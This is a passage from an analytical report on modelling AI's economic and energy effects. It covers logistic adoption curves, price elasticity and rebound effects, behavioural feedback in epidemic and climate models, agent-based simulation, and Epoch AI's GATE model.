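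Korinek and colleagues allow for this by setting diffusion in mid-2026 at 10%, well below the 18% of firms in the survey. The size of the discount is a judgement, but we can check it against the hours data. The model starts with AI able to help with 14% of tasks, which implies that people do 1.4% of all work with AI (0.14 × 0.10). Workers report about four times as much. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the model weights tasks by pay and its 14% counts assistive use at half weight. But even half the reported hours would be about double the model's figure.

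So the affected share and diffusion have to be chosen together. If AI suits 14% of work, 5.3 to 6.3% of hours means diffusion is already 38 to 45%. If AI suits half of all work, as the broader ratings by Eloundou and colleagues suggest, the same hours mean diffusion is 11 to 13%. A diffusion figure of 10% fits the second assumption much better than the first.

Better surveys would reduce the guesswork about adoption. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey of firms by the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers the share of firms using AI, the percentage of staff who use it and how often they do so. Multiplying such figures together gives a much closer estimate of diffusion than the share of firms alone.

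### The logistic curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the last users join. Modellers describe this S shape with a logistic curve:

*d*(*t*) = *D* / (1 + e^(−κ(*t* − τ)))

*D* is the ceiling, the level at which diffusion stops rising, and the slope, κ, sets the speed. The midpoint, τ, is the date when diffusion reaches half its ceiling. Nobody knows that date in advance, so modellers usually fix the curve with a starting value instead, such as 10% in mid-2026.

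On this curve, the ratio of diffusion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, *d* / (*D* − *d*), grows by a factor of e^κ each year. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio is 1/9 at 10% diffusion and 2/3 at 40%, a sixfold increase. If diffusion rises from 10% to 40% in the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, the slope κ is ln(6) / 3.5, or about 0.51 a year.

The starting value strongly affects projected diffusion. With the slope held at 0.51 and the ceiling at 100%, starting from 5% instead of 10% gives 24% diffusion in 2030, while starting from 15% gives 51%. Uncertainty about current adoption alone therefore produces a 2030 range from a little above the modest scenario to well above the substantial one.

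### How long the three scenarios stay close together

With a ceiling of 100%, the three diffusion values that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 imply the following paths.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, κ, per year | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Mid-2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mid-2027 | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Mid-2028 | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Mid-2029 | 18% | 34% | 51% |
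| Start of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

In mid-2027 the modest and extreme adoption paths are less than 7 percentage points apart. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17.3% in about two months, according to EIG, a Washington research group. The new wording raised measured adoption by as much as the gap that would open between the slowest and fastest paths in a year.

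The time needed to tell the paths apart depends on how accurate the data are. If measurements of the adoption level could be wrong by 7 points, neighbouring paths become distinguishable in spring 2028. If they could be wrong by 14 points, which is the gap between the Census survey's plain and staff-weighted figures, it takes until spring 2029, less than a year before the model's target date.

A single survey with unchanged wording works better, because a constant error cancels out when one year is compared with the next. The paths rise by about 2, 6 and 9 points over the first year, so a survey with a random error of one point would probably separate them by mid-2027. The hours data are noisier. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported a figure of 5.2% for January and February 2026, and the next two readings were 6.3% and 5.3%. Swings of a fifth would hide the differences between the paths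 for about two years.

Even then, a modeller would know only how fast adoption has been, and the speed can change. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the Census data collected under the original wording and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. On a logistic curve with a fixed slope, growth would have risen by only about half over the same range of adoption levels. Poleg picked the date of the break from the data, so the result is exploratory, but a curve fitted in mid-2024 would have missed most of the next year's growth.

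If the ministry's country of 10 million workers matches the substantial scenario in everything except diffusion, AI takes over the work of about 340,000 people at 20% diffusion, 675,000 at 40% and a million at 60%. The ministry would have to hire trainers and build courses for displaced workers while all three outcomes are still plausible.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

On a logistic curve, diffusion grows at a proportional rate of κ(1 − *d*/*D*) a year, where *d* is current diffusion and *D* is its ceiling. The ceiling affects growth only through the ratio *d*/*D*, which is small early in adoption. At 10% diffusion, the term in brackets is 0.90 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.83 if it is 60%. A slightly higher κ with the lower ceiling would give the same growth rate, so the growth rate at this stage can't show which ceiling applies.

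The problem is serious in the Census data. Under the Census's broader wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Each curve below fits both readings exactly.

| Assumed ceiling | Slope that fits | Share in April 2026 | Share at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 21.4% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.84 | 21.0% | 38% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 20.8% | 50% |
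| 100% | 0.50 | 20.7% | 63% |

The four curves differ by less than a percentage point halfway through the period and by 33 points in 2030. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports an actual share between 17 and 20% up to early May 2026, below all four curves, so growth was picking up and there is no sign of a ceiling yet. That is evidence against a 30% ceiling but hardly helps to choose among the other three. The curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% will be 1.4 points apart in autumn 2027 and 5 points apart a year later.

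Evidence about the ceiling has to come from other sources, such as the most advanced users. Bonney and colleagues report that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already use AI, so the ceiling for firms of that type cannot be 40%. Gallup found in August 2026 that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, against 8 to 17% in seven other industries. A fitted curve cannot show whether those seven will catch up, because that depends on the work, its rules and its customers.

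### Corn, electricity and chatbots

Because the data on AI adoption cover only a short period, modellers take the slope of the adoption curve from an older technology. Their choice of technology, known as the reference class, can determine the result.

In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States. Farmers in Iowa increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from about a tenth to about nine tenths in four or five years. Farmers in the South started later, moved more slowly and stopped at a lower ceiling. Griliches attributed much of the difference to profit, since hybrid seed was worth more to farmers where yields were already high.

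US factories were slow to adopt electric power. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. The big productivity gains came once owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one central engine.

These histories translate into slopes that a modeller can compare with the scenarios.

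| Technology and measure | Approximate slope per year, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 0.15 |
| Hybrid corn, share of Iowa corn land | 0.9–1.1 |
| AI, share of US firms, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 |
| Generative AI, share of US work hours, 2024 to 2026 | 0.13–0.26 |
| Korinek and colleagues' scenarios | 0.23, 0.51, 0.74 |

Hybrid corn spread through Iowa faster than AI does in the extreme scenario, so history does not always favour slow adoption. Farmers could plant the new seed with the equipment they already had and see the result by autumn. Chatbots are similar in that people can use them on devices they already own. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

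But that comparison counts everyone who uses the technology, however little. Hours of use are closer to the input the model requires, and their growth has a slope nearer to electricity's. The lower figure in the table uses the August 2026 reading, and the higher figure uses the second-quarter reading. I think chatbots are a good guide to how many people will try AI, while electricity is a better guide to how much work they will move onto it, at least where firms must reorganise first. AI agents that carry out whole tasks could weaken the comparison with electricity, because they might do some of the reorganising.

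Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's often-cited 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and newer technologies sooner. This average mostly reflects the delay before adoption begins. AI is past that stage in rich countries, so the average is no guide to how quickly its use will grow there.

The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* makes the countries' figures on firms' AI use comparable, then projects adoption over ten years in three scenarios, from slow to fast. The projected productivity gains for the countries most exposed to AI differ about threefold between the scenarios. In several other G7 countries the gains are up to 50% smaller, partly because the OECD assumes slower adoption there.

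Over a ten-year horizon, the result depends mostly on the ceiling. If the paths to 20%, 40% and 60% in 2030 continue to mid-2036 with a ceiling of 100%, they reach 53%, 95% and over 99%, so the threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. For a projection to 2030, a modeller should spend more effort on the start and the slope.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to fit one curve to figures with different definitions by mistake, because the Census Bureau publishes them all under the same survey name. Joining the 10% of September 2025 to the 24.6% of October 2026 gives a slope of about 1.0 and puts 90% of firms on AI by 2030. Using only the readings taken under one wording gives a slope of 0.50 and puts 63% of firms on AI by then. The series broke again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to start asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used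 to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now don't know whether they use it, compared with the 10 to 11% that Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, but a careful modeller would start a new series at that date.

Counting people who have only tried AI as users inflates a model's starting value for adoption. In the Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 30% used it frequently and 15% used it daily. A model that sets adoption at 52% instead of 15% produces a productivity gain about three and a half times as large from the same technology.

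Assuming a ceiling of 100% does little harm in Korinek and colleagues' model, which fixes the 2030 values and ends in that year, but it matters a great deal to anyone who extends the curves. The modest path reaches 20% in 2030 and, with a ceiling of 100%, 72% in 2040. With a ceiling of 25%, a curve with the same starting and 2030 values levels off at 25%.

Modellers also tend to set adoption separately from capability and price. Cheaper systems raise both the speed and the ceiling of adoption, as Griliches found for corn and Svanberg and colleagues' estimates suggest for vision tasks. But adoption depends on more than capability. Bick and colleagues find that ratings of what AI can do explain only some of the variation in use between occupations, and only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. It makes sense to give each capability scenario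 its own adoption speed and ceiling, then add a few runs in which capability and adoption don't match. In one of these, firms could adopt very capable AI slowly, much as factory owners did with electric motors.

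## Modelling how people respond once AI is in use

An adoption curve shows how much people use AI, but not how their behaviour changes as a result. People send more queries when queries get cheaper, reorganise their work around the tool, and sometimes abandon it after a bad accident. A model that represents these responses with a fixed number can get the size, or even the sign, of an effect wrong.

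Suppose a new chip halves both the electricity and the price of an AI query. If people send exactly as many queries as before, total electricity use halves. To allow for a response, modellers use the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of queries by 2^ε. Each query needs half as much electricity, so total use changes by a factor of

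2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε − 1)

Total use falls to 0.71 of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 1.41 times that level with an elasticity of 1.5. With an elasticity of 1, the extra queries cancel the saving. Holding the number of queries fixed in effect assumes an elasticity of zero, which gives the largest possible saving.

Economists call it a rebound effect when people respond to a more efficient technology by using it more, which offsets some of the expected savings. If total resource use rises as a result, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

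The same arithmetic applies to jobs. Suppose the ministry's country has 100,000 translators, and AI halves both the labour in a translated page and its price. The country then needs about 71,000 translators if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and about 141,000 if it is 1.5. The formula for the share of tasks that labour loses has no term for extra demand, so it gives the same answer in both cases. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in 19th-century America, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth.

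### How strongly demand responds to price

Few people have measured the elasticity of demand for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above one, using records from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to hundreds of models. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) projects AI's electricity use with the integrated assessment model GCAM and assumes an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing costs are small compared with the value of AI services. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) found no estimate for computing in general but listed three for rented cloud computers.

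The last column below shows what each value implies if the electricity and the price of a unit of computing both fall tenfold.

| Estimate or assumption | Elasticity | Total electricity use, old level = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, assumption | 0.2–0.7 | 0.16–0.50 |
| Cloud computing, a 2025 estimate | About 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Cloud computing, average for groups of machines | 0.63–0.94 | 0.43–0.87 |
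| Language models, Demirer and colleagues | Just above 1 (here 1.1) | 1.26 |
| Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 1.2 | 1.58 |

The GCAM study allows only elasticities below 1. This assumption guarantees that, other things equal, better efficiency lowers electricity use in the model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox, and a rise of a quarter in electricity use after a tenfold improvement in efficiency is modest. But an elasticity just above 1 still means that better efficiency saves no electricity.

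Their estimate could be too high for a long-run model because some of the response to a price cut may come from customers switching from another model, which adds nothing to total use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, found that some new models brought new use while others mostly replaced existing use. The estimate could also be too low, because developers need time to build products around cheaper models, so the long-run response is probably stronger than the short-run one.

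*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses pay high prices for models that do critical work, while hobbyists favour cheap ones. But when some models became very cheap, people used them for so many more tasks that total use rose sharply. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones tends to understate the response to price, because the expensive ones are usually better.

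Growth in AI use is a poor guide to how strongly people respond to falling prices. Weekly volume on OpenRouter rose nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Over the same period, models improved, new customers joined the platform, and people began to run agents that use far more tokens per task. A modeller who attributes all the growth to falling prices will greatly overestimate the price elasticity of demand.

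Price and energy also need separate inputs, because they rarely fall by the same proportion. If a chip halves the electricity per query but electricity is a small part of the cost, the price might fall by only 10%. The price elasticity of demand would then have to exceed 6.6 for total electricity use to rise. If chips also get cheaper and the price falls to a quarter of its original level, an elasticity above 0.5 is enough.

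Hull and Sattath show how a change that looks certain to save electricity can increase its use. Bitcoin's computers use electricity on calculations that have no use outside Bitcoin, and some computer scientists propose replacing these with useful work, such as the matrix multiplications behind AI. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, useful computing takes 1 unit of electricity and mining takes 0.25. After the switch, the mining reward acts as a subsidy for useful computing and lowers its price by a sixth. If the price elasticity of demand starts at 3, customers buy 50% more computing, and total electricity use rises from 1.25 to 1.5 units. If it starts at 0.5, the same equations give a total of 1.11 units, a saving of 11%.

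### The record of data-centre forecasts

Forecasters have overestimated the electricity use of computers before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could take half of US electricity production within a decade, but the actual share stayed far below that. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Science* that the computing work of the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours. Owners bought more efficient servers, left fewer of them idle and moved work into large, well-cooled buildings. Forecasts that extended the growth in computing and held efficiency fixed did not account for these changes.

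A table in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) shows electricity use by data centres, excluding cryptocurrency, rising from 200 TWh in 2015 to between 240 and 340 TWh in 2022. Since even the estimate for a past year is a range, part of the uncertainty about future use comes from not knowing present use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, although the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Simple text queries now use very little electricity, but video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more per query.

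Those two facts imply that people did about 15 times as much AI work in 2025 as in 2024, measured in tasks of constant difficulty (1.5 × 10). If price had also fallen tenfold and nothing else had changed, the elasticity would be ln 15 / ln 10, or 1.18. The same method gives 1.03 for Masanet and colleagues' figures for 2010 to 2018. Neither is a true elasticity, because demand also grew for other reasons, but the comparison shows how sensitive the outcome is to small differences in elasticity near 1. The value of 1.18 goes with a 50% rise in one year, and 1.03 goes with a 6% rise in eight years.

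The IEA's central projection for data centre energy demand in 2030 has barely changed since 2025, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported much the same outlook in November 2026. The range widens quickly after 2030. The high case for 2035 in the agency's 2025 report is 45% above its central case, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. In the near term, shortages of grid connections, chips and memory limit how much anyone can build, so supply matters more than demand. Once suppliers catch up, how people respond to price becomes important again.

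Opinions differ on whether demand will ever level off. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that it will not for reasoning models, because more computing keeps improving their answers and developers will therefore use every efficiency gain for longer reasoning. Consistent with this, *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports that Meta found its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains encouraged new uses. But customers will pay for better answers only while the answers are worth more than they cost, and the 2025 paper on reasoning models does not estimate when that will stop being true.

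AI also affects energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% if firms adopt them widely. The two effects are about the same size, so whether AI raises or lowers this energy use depends on what firms do. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) finds that the net change differs between sectors.

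### Driverless cars and the value of time

The earlier driverless-car example used invented numbers. Two American studies from 2016 used published estimates, and their results range from large savings to large increases.

*Help or hindrance?* (Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby, 2016) estimates how automation could change the energy a vehicle uses per kilometre and the distance people travel, then multiplies the two. Computers can drive more smoothly and in close convoys, and people who don't drive themselves may accept smaller cars that accelerate more slowly. But automation also makes travel easier, so people travel more. The paper's four scenarios assume that nearly every vehicle is automated.

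| Scenario | What happens | Change in road energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Have our cake and eat it too | All energy savings arrive, travel rises slightly | About −45% |
| Stuck in the middle | More travel offsets part of the savings | −9% |
| Strong responses | Savings and extra travel are both at their maximum | About 0 |
| Dystopian nightmare | No savings, much more and faster travel | More than doubles |

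Wadud and colleagues call the last scenario highly unlikely. Stephens, Gonder and colleagues (2016), in *Estimated Bounds and Important Factors for Fuel Use and Consumer Costs*, found an even wider range for cars and other light vehicles, from under 40% of present fuel use to three times present use. Easier travel was the largest cause of the increase, followed by empty cars driving around and by higher speeds. The behavioural response becomes large only when the driver can do something else. For partial automation, where the driver still has to pay attention, the range was only about ±10%.

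The reason is that a driver's time is the largest single cost of driving. In Wadud and colleagues' figures, an average US car costs 71.9 cents per kilometre, of which 31.1 cents is the driver's time. Suppose automation halves the cost of that time and cuts insurance by 80%. The total falls to 52.1 cents, or 72% of its old level. Wadud and colleagues convert this into extra travel with the formula

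distance after / distance before = (cost after / cost before)^(−ε)

Published long-run elasticities include values from 1.0 to 2.3. With an elasticity of 1, people drive 38% further, and with an elasticity of 2, they drive 90% further. If the cars also use 40% less energy per kilometre, total energy use falls by 17% in the first case and rises by 14% in the second. Engineering tests could not show which result to expect, because the car is the same in both cases.

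Wadud and colleagues estimate that extra travel by car could range from 4% to about 60%. They did not vary the elasticity of travel with respect to cost when calculating this range, and they note that doing so would widen it. They also warn that researchers measured these elasticities on much smaller changes in cost. Their method also leaves out congestion from the extra traffic, which would discourage some of the travel.

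In 2016, nobody knew how much less people would mind time spent in a driverless car. Mustapha Harb and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate having a driverless car. The participants' cars travelled 83% further than usual, partly because people sent the chauffeur on errands alone. A trial of 13 volunteers with a free driver is weak evidence, but the increase is above the top of Wadud and colleagues' range for cars.

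### Changing how the work is done

Cheaper travel or computing changes how much of it people use. AI also changes how people do a task, which can determine whether using AI is worthwhile.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider a clinic deciding whether its radiologists should read scans with AI. In their invented figures, the AI raises the share of cancers found from 72.5% to 80%, and the value of the diagnoses to the clinic from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But for 1% of patients, the AI leads the radiologist to miss a cancer he or she would have found alone, which can result in an inquiry and a lawsuit. Including these consequences lowers the value to the clinic to 0.15, so the clinic is better off without the AI, even though its patients would benefit from it.

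A small change in procedure, such as asking radiologists to record their own verdict before they see the AI's, can reverse this. If the change lets them find the cancer in just 2 more of every 1,000 patients, both of whom they would have diagnosed correctly alone, the value rises to 0.22 and the AI is worth using again. A model that treats accuracy as a fixed property of the software would predict neither the clinic's refusal nor the change in procedure that reverses it.

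New ways of working also create tasks, which matters for the reinstatement ratio, ρ. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of them. Some teachers, for example, spent time checking whether pupils had written their homework with ChatGPT. The data are from 2023 and 2024, before agents came into wide use. They show how many workers had new tasks, but not how much work those tasks involved.

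### Reacting to harm and to forecasts

Public reactions to accidents can affect adoption more than average performance does. Lehner and Yeo give the example of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023, a study found that its cars in San Francisco were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the victim about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took all the taxis off the road and ended its investment about a year later. A logistic adoption curve only rises, so no choice of slope or ceiling could have reproduced this fall in use.

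People also react to forecasts. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. A national survey of Canadian medical students, published by Bo Gong and colleagues in 2019, found that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice would not consider it because of worries about AI. If enough students act this way, a forecast of too few jobs helps cause a shortage of radiologists. A ministry that publishes an estimate of job losses faces the same problem, since workers may leave an occupation earlier than modelled and employers may stop hiring for it.

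### What epidemic modellers gained

Covid gave modellers an unusually good test of whether including people's reactions improves forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams, and anyone could later compare them with actual deaths.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 61 COVID-19 models, using 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that fitted curves to past data did well for the first four or five weeks. After that, models that represented how infection spreads did better. Rahmandad and colleagues found only one model that let behaviour depend on the course of the epidemic, by switching restrictions on when projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* also found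 only one model that assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

Rahmandad and colleagues then built a very simple model of their own, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and finally removed. They added one equation for the response to risk:

β = β₀ × *w* / (1 + α*f*)^γ

Here β is the rate at which infection spreads, β₀ is that rate when nobody is worried, and *w* adjusts for the weather. Perceived risk, *f*, is the recent death rate per person, delayed because people take time to notice. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people and governments react. When deaths rise, people cut their contacts and infections fall, then deaths fall, people relax and the next wave begins.

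The model made forecasts as if on each of 46 past dates, for 53 states and territories, and these were compared with 46,116 recorded outcomes. It did better than the median of all the models combined, which is hard to beat, and came second among individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the response equation, it did worse than most models in the CDC's collection, and no other feature mattered as much.

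The equation also explains why a forecast that next month's deaths would equal this week's beat many of the elaborate models. Because people become more careful when deaths rise and less careful when they fall, each infected person tends to infect about one other, and the number of deaths changes slowly. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* reaches the same conclusion and gives an earlier example, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which caused far fewer cases than models had predicted. Those models had included official containment measures but not the changes people made on their own.

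Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events it forecasts, so hindsight may have helped them. Their data also end before mass vaccination and the Delta variant changed the trend in deaths. The states' epidemics rose and fell together, so the 46,116 comparisons provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

### Climate models with people in them

Climate researchers usually feed emissions into a climate model from a separate scenario, so warming in the model never changes what people do. In two well-known studies, warming changes people's behaviour, which in turn changes emissions.

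In 2018 Brian Beckage and colleagues linked a climate model called C-ROADS to a psychological model in which extreme weather changes people's attitudes and then their emissions. The climate model alone projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. The linked models projected 3.4 to 6.2 °C, depending on assumptions about how people respond. That 2.8 °C spread was nearly as wide as the 3.5 °C spread from uncertainty about the physics.

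In 2022, Frances Moore and colleagues built a model that included public opinion, political institutions, the cost of clean technology and the climate, and ran it 100,000 times. They gave more weight to runs that matched the recent history of opinion and policy. Warming in 2100 mostly fell between 1.8 and 3.6 °C.

The studies are not directly comparable, because they model different responses and start from different assumptions about policy. No one can check their results against the outcome either, as Rahmandad and colleagues could with deaths. Still, they show two uses of behavioural modelling. Beckage and colleagues used it to find out how much of the uncertainty a standard model had left out, and Moore and colleagues used past behaviour to judge which futures were more plausible.

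### Four ways to include a response

A modeller can choose among four methods, which need increasing amounts of data.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | A lowest and a highest plausible value | Whether the response matters at all | The response stays the same however much prices or harms change |
| Estimated elasticity | Prices that changed for reasons unrelated to demand | The sign and rough size of a rebound | Unreliable for price changes much larger than those in the data |
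| Feedback equation | A history in which both the behaviour and its cause rose and fell | Waves, plateaus and reversals | Early data cannot separate its parameters |
| Simulated agents | Rules for each kind of person or firm, and facts to check them against | Effects of networks, contracts and bankruptcies | Many settings and few data to test them |

An agent-based simulation represents each firm or person as a separate agent and lets the agents influence one another. Until recently, modellers wrote each agent's rules by hand, but some now let a language model make the decisions.

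Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms in 11 sectors to test whether insurance against AI failures would speed up adoption. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to buy AI services and insurance, and negotiated the contracts. To generate realistic failures, an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as clearing out files and drafting emails, and a program recorded its mistakes. After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance available and 4.3 without it.

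These figures come from three runs of each version, so the bankruptcy result compares 4 failures with 13. The realism checks are also weaker than they sound. One test is meant to show that firms have limited attention, since each considers only three of the four AI suppliers, but the program never shows them more than three. Other tests check whether adoption spreads in patterns known from other technologies, which many wrong models could also pass. In the Census survey, about a quarter of real US firms used AI in October 2026. The simulation is more useful for suggesting how insurance could affect adoption than for estimating the size of the effect.

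### Parameters that nobody can estimate

A common objection to modelling people's responses is that each one adds parameters that nobody can estimate. A model with a fixed number of queries at least has one fewer doubtful input.

The objection is partly right. In Rahmandad and colleagues' equation, for example, α = 1 with γ = 2 and α = 2 with γ = 1 have nearly the same effect at low risk. When *f* is 0.05, both cut the spread of infection by 9%. When *f* is 2, the first cuts it by 89% and the second by 80%. Modellers cannot distinguish the two using data from a mild early period, just as they cannot estimate the ceiling on adoption from early adoption data. Covid modellers could overcome this problem because they had weekly deaths for more than fifty places over several waves. AI modellers have a few years of data, mostly for one country, in which nearly every measure has risen.

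A model that leaves out how people respond to AI effectively sets that response to zero, which is often the least plausible value. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* finds that epidemic models with fixed behaviour misjudge both how contagious a disease is and how many people it will eventually infect, so the omission distorts other estimates too.

People's responses can also narrow the range of results. Suppose each person infected with a disease would infect either 2.5 or 5 others if nobody reacted. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new infections would differ about a thousandfold between the two cases. In the equation with γ = 1, people react until each case leads to one more, which happens when α*f* reaches 1.5 in the first case and 4 in the second. The death rates then differ by a factor of 2.7, ignoring immunity.

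For most models of AI's effects, the sensible compromise is to use one behavioural parameter and find its break-even value, the point at which the conclusion changes. Modellers then need to judge only which side of that value the parameter lies on, not measure it exactly. In the car example, where costs fall to 72% of their original level and energy use per kilometre falls by 40%, total energy use rises if the elasticity exceeds 1.6. Published values run from 1.0 to 2.3, so total energy use could rise or fall, and a report should say so. Simulated agents are harder to defend when the aim is a number, because they add dozens of settings and no one can find a break-even value for each.

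### What usage logs and experiments can supply

Usage logs record what people did, at what price, and when they switched to another model. They are accurate about details that surveys rely on people to remember. But each set of logs covers only one service's customers, who may not be typical. On OpenRouter, for example, programming makes up half of the classified tokens, which is far from the mix in typical office work. Logs also don't show what people would have done without AI. And if a company cuts its prices because demand is weak, its logs will make customers look less responsive to price than they are.

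Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues gave some workers an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and writing software they already used. The six-month trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half, workers who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of workers' tasks.

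For an impact model, this suggests that in the first months people keep the same job and finish parts of it sooner. The long-run response remains uncertain because individual workers received the tool while their colleagues, managers and procedures stayed the same, and one person can rarely reorganise a department. An experiment that gave AI to whole teams or offices would come closer to measuring the response that matters for jobs.

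The ministry could run its own trial by offering subsidised AI services to several hundred small firms, varying the subsidy at random, and recording for two years how much the firms use the services, what they charge their own customers and how many people they employ. Comparing firms with different subsidies would show how AI use responds to price, and the payroll records would show whether firms that lower their own prices attract enough new customers to keep their staff employed. The trial would not show how much of a subsidised firm's growth came from taking customers from unsubsidised rivals. To measure that, the ministry would have to subsidise every firm of one kind in some towns and none in others.

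## Testing the model's structure as well as its numbers

Even a perfect trial would only give the ministry better numbers for its model. Those numbers would not reveal anything the equations leave out, such as shops losing customers when many people lose their jobs. A sensitivity analysis would not reveal it either, because it changes the inputs but keeps the same equations. Sobol indices divide up the variance in a model's results, which may reflect only a small part of the uncertainty about the world.

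The finding that behaviour drives the range is weaker because it depends on which factors the model includes. In the formula for lost tasks, the three behavioural parameters accounted for 72% of the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios. The formula has no terms for spending on chips, the price of AI or a fall in consumer demand, so these could not account for any of the gap. Adoption would account for 0% in a model that calculated what AI can do from spending on chips and assumed that everyone adopts it at once. Epoch AI's GATE is close to such a model.

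### How GATE works

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules. The compute module models how spending on chips and on research into better hardware and software increases "effective compute", the amount of calculation available after allowing for better algorithms. Research has diminishing returns, and building data centres and chip factories quickly costs more than building them slowly.

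The automation module turns computing power into work. Up to a threshold, bigger training runs don't increase the share of tasks AI can do. Above it, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points until AI can do all tasks. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold, and AI can do no tasks at the threshold, each tenfold increase adds 20 points. The module uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person.

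The economy module combines people, digital workers, buildings, machines and natural resources into output. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which lead to more automation and output. This loop accelerates growth because an economy can build computers much faster than its population grows.

Bottlenecks slow the loop. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, is about 0.6. Because this is below 1, the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the whole economy, however cheap the other tasks become.

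### One planner and two kinds of worker

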